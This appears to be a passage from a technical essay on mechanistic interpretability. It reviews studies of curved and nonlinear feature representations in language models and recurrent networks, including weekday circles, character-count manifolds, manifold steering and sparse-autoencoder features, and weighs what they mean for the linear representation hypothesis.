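Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers rather than rotating a calendar circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition uses waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from this prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model typically answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across prompts about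 months, over 60% of these interventions gave the expected sum (counting answers that were 100 too high), and none gave a month.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons in that layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. A circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

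This doesn't contradict the patching results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the month at its own token. A model can get the starting month from the circle without using the circle to do the addition. So we can't infer a model's algorithm from the shape of a feature.

Lee and colleagues cite a related finding by Lei and Cooper (2025), that Llama 3 70B represents the elements of the periodic table on a spiral. This spiral fits linear dynamics less well than a helix of numbers does. If its angle tracks an element's column, the step from one element to the next can't be a fixed rotation, because the rows vary in length from 2 to 32 elements.

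### Counting characters

Many texts have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them has to detect when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an *R*² of 0.985, so by the usual standard for probes, the count has a linear representation.

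The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these dimensions from an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations in these dimensions with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

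They give two reasons why a curve is better than a line here. The first is resolution, since a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. If 150 counts lie along one ray, either neighbouring counts are very close together or the largest count needs a very long vector. Normalisation makes this worse because it removes most differences in length.

The second reason is that an attention head can compare two curves. In a simplified version with one circle, let the count *i* be at angle ω*i* and the line width *k* at angle ω*k*. If a matrix rotates the count by 5ω, its dot product with the width is

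cos(ω(*k* − *i* − 5)),

which is largest when five characters remain. If the count and the width were each a single number, the score would contain their product, which grows with both and has no peak at a particular difference. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that shift the count curve in this way. Several heads with different shifts together give a precise estimate of the space left.

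The curve is useful because attention reads activations linearly. This linear reading is why the architecture favours features that a weighted sum can recover, and it can also lead the architecture to favour features with more than one dimension.

### Steering along curves

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along such curves with steering in straight lines. In layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly through the days in between, while steering in a straight line often made it jump between days that are not neighbours.

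They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it:

| Concept | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for intermediate answers, which naturally produce ordinary outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence from the reverse experiment, in which they searched for activations that would produce a given path of ordinary outputs, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

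It is less clear whether the points between two days represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output then changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. They suggest that steering at layer 28 looks smooth because little computation remains before the output.

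Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. They tried the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activations towards Sunday. The time of day did shift the activations, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

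After "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", which leaves the day uncertain, the activations also stayed close to the angle of one of the two days instead of filling the gap between them, but they moved 21–27% closer to the centre. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause equally for all seven days.

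The weekday circle is therefore probably seven points rather than a continuous ring. This doesn't affect the Koopman account, since the pointer with twelve positions also has nothing between its positions. But it makes the claim that weekdays are a two-dimensional feature less certain, because seven separate states could also be seven one-dimensional features whose directions overlap.

### Position stored as magnitude

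Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the clearest counterexample to linear readability in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The network can store the tokens only in its hidden state, a list of 48 to 1,024 numbers depending on the network's size. Networks of every size tested repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly.

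The smallest networks gave each token the same direction at every position and used the vector's length to mark the position. A toy version has two tokens, with directions (1, 0) for "a" and (0, 1) for "b", and shrinks the second token to a tenth of its length:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

A linear probe can recover the first token by checking which number is larger. But all four states lie on one straight line, in the order of the table, and the second token alternates along that line. A weighted sum can only rise, fall or stay constant along a line, so no threshold on that sum can tell whether the second token is "a" or "b". To read the second token, the network must first identify the first one and subtract it. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

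They tested three ways of replacing a token in the hidden state. The first two swap a linear subspace, for either a single position or a pair of neighbouring tokens. The third adds the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the right sequence:

| Size of hidden state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
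|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence for a magnitude code is that the third method works where the linear methods fail. Its success alone isn't enough, because it also works on large networks, which do have a linear subspace for each position. In the networks with 64 numbers, ordinary linear and nonlinear probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed.

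This code counts against the Koopman account as well as the strong hypothesis. The repeat task has a simple closed set of observables, each of which is 1 if a given token is at a given place in the queue and 0 otherwise. When the network outputs a token, every token behind it moves up one place, so the next value of "b is second" is the current value of "b is third". There are only 9·30 = 270 such observables, yet the small networks don't store them along directions. The code doesn't count against the argument from forecasts to probes, because that argument applies only to networks that predict all horizons at once, and these networks output one token at a time.

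Addition partly works even here, since the hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each token at each position, and interventions can change it by adding vectors. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

| Feature | Lies along one direction | Linear probes recover it | A matrix gives its next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | No | Yes, as cosine and sine | Yes |
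| Numbers on a helix | No | Yes | Yes, with a constant |
| Character counts | No | Yes, with some error | Approximately |
| Stored tokens in small GRUs | No | Only the first token | No |

Lee and colleagues also list centroid-based codes, which Walker and colleagues (2025) reported for handwritten digits in the vision model DINOv2 and for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large. Codes based on central points are not necessarily nonlinear. Choosing the nearer of two fixed points *c*₁ and *c*₂ only requires a weighted sum of the activations *h*, because

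‖*h* − *c*₁‖² − ‖*h* − *c*₂‖² = −2*h*·(*c*₁ − *c*₂) + constant.

Checking whether *h* is within a certain distance of one point, by contrast, is nonlinear.

### How sparse autoencoders break up curves

A sparse autoencoder represents a feature using sums of a few directions, whatever the feature's shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways it can capture a curve: with a small group of directions whose span contains the whole curve, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it.

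Engels and colleagues explain that the sparsity penalty favours features that each cover a short stretch of the circle. Four directions, two opposite ones along each axis, can reproduce a circle exactly, but almost every point needs two of them at once. If only one direction may be active at a time, twelve evenly spaced directions reproduce the circle with an average squared error of 2.3%, and 24 reduce the error to 0.6%. A larger autoencoder can therefore find more "features" in the same circle.

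In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features cover the curve of character counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. These are easy to recognize as related, but features that cover the same curve aren't always. Goodfire found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split it into 23 features, and none of the automatically generated labels was about rhyme. The labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and human evolutionary history.

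So a long list of understandable directions is weaker evidence for the strong hypothesis than it seems, because some of those directions may be pieces of curves. Linear probes can mislead in a similar way, as the *R*² of 0.985 for character counts shows. But separate directions are sometimes the better description. If the weekday circle consists of seven distinct states, an autoencoder that finds one feature per day has not split up a continuous curve.

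### Changing the feature to save the hypothesis

A defender of the strong hypothesis can answer most of these cases by choosing different features. The weekday circle can be treated as two features, its cosine and its sine, or as seven, one per day, with directions about 51 degrees apart. Engels and colleagues rule out only perpendicular parts, and superposition allows directions to overlap, so the seven-feature description remains possible. It has some difficulty with uncertain dates, though. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" were both half active, their sum would point between the two days, which is not what Gupta and colleagues observed.

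Othello, where relabelling the discs made the board linearly readable, is the best precedent for this defence. But some relabelling always works, because each number in an activation vector is a function of the input and lies along a direction by definition. If any function may count as a feature, every network satisfies the strong hypothesis. Allowing the activations to be transformed first would be just as permissive. Csordás and colleagues describe a nonlinear transformation that separates the stored tokens in the hidden state, but this doesn't make the original encoding linear.

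Lee and colleagues give a falsifiable definition that fixes the feature and the model, though they warn that even then a result may not carry over to another model. Fixing both is right but not enough, because a researcher can still try many features and name the one that worked. We also need a reason, independent of the probe's success, for choosing the feature. In Othello, that reason came from the rules of the game, and steering confirmed the choice. For weekdays, the cycle is a reason to choose cosine and sine, and patching confirms that the circle matters.

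This defence fails for the small GRUs. The task defines the features, since the network has to output the second token, but no linear probe recovers that token. A defender could still reasonably say that the hypothesis concerns large networks, and the larger GRUs do store positions linearly, but this claim is weaker than the strong form of the hypothesis.

### Where such features should appear

If features took their shape directly from the world, every network that represents a cyclic quantity should represent it as a circle with that quantity's period. The weekday and month circles fit this prediction, but the number helix doesn't, because nothing about addition favours a period of 10. GPT-J's activations also jump between 99 and 100, where only the notation changes. Time passes continuously, but the weekday circle seems to have nothing between its seven points.

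The statistics of text explain these details better. People write numbers in base ten, and they have seven names for the days and none for the points in between. But the statistics can't explain the magnitude code, because all the GRUs were trained on the same kind of random sequences and only the small ones lacked linear codes.

An architectural explanation predicts nonlinear or curved features where space is scarce and later computation can decode them, and flatter features close to a linear readout. The GRUs fit the first prediction, but limited space doesn't fully explain their magnitude code, because networks of the same small size learned linear subspaces when they did not receive their own outputs as input. That feedback lets a network remove one token at a time, so the magnitude code appears only where the network can decode it.

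Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the second part. About 90% of the way through the network, its representations of the space left on the line and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. A flat boundary then separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. However, the curvature may be moderate simply because these counts go only up to about 15 and need less resolution.

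The helix is already present after GPT-J's first layer, the character curve appears in the first two layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the weekday circles are in early and middle layers. These cases don't support the pattern in the survey by Lee and colleagues, where nonlinear representations were most often in the last layer.

The training objective is the hardest of these causes to assess, because none of the studies of language models changed it. The repeat task would be a good place to try changing it. If a small GRU had to output all nine tokens at once through a linear readout, it could no longer read and remove them one by one, so its hidden state would have to make the token at every position linearly readable.
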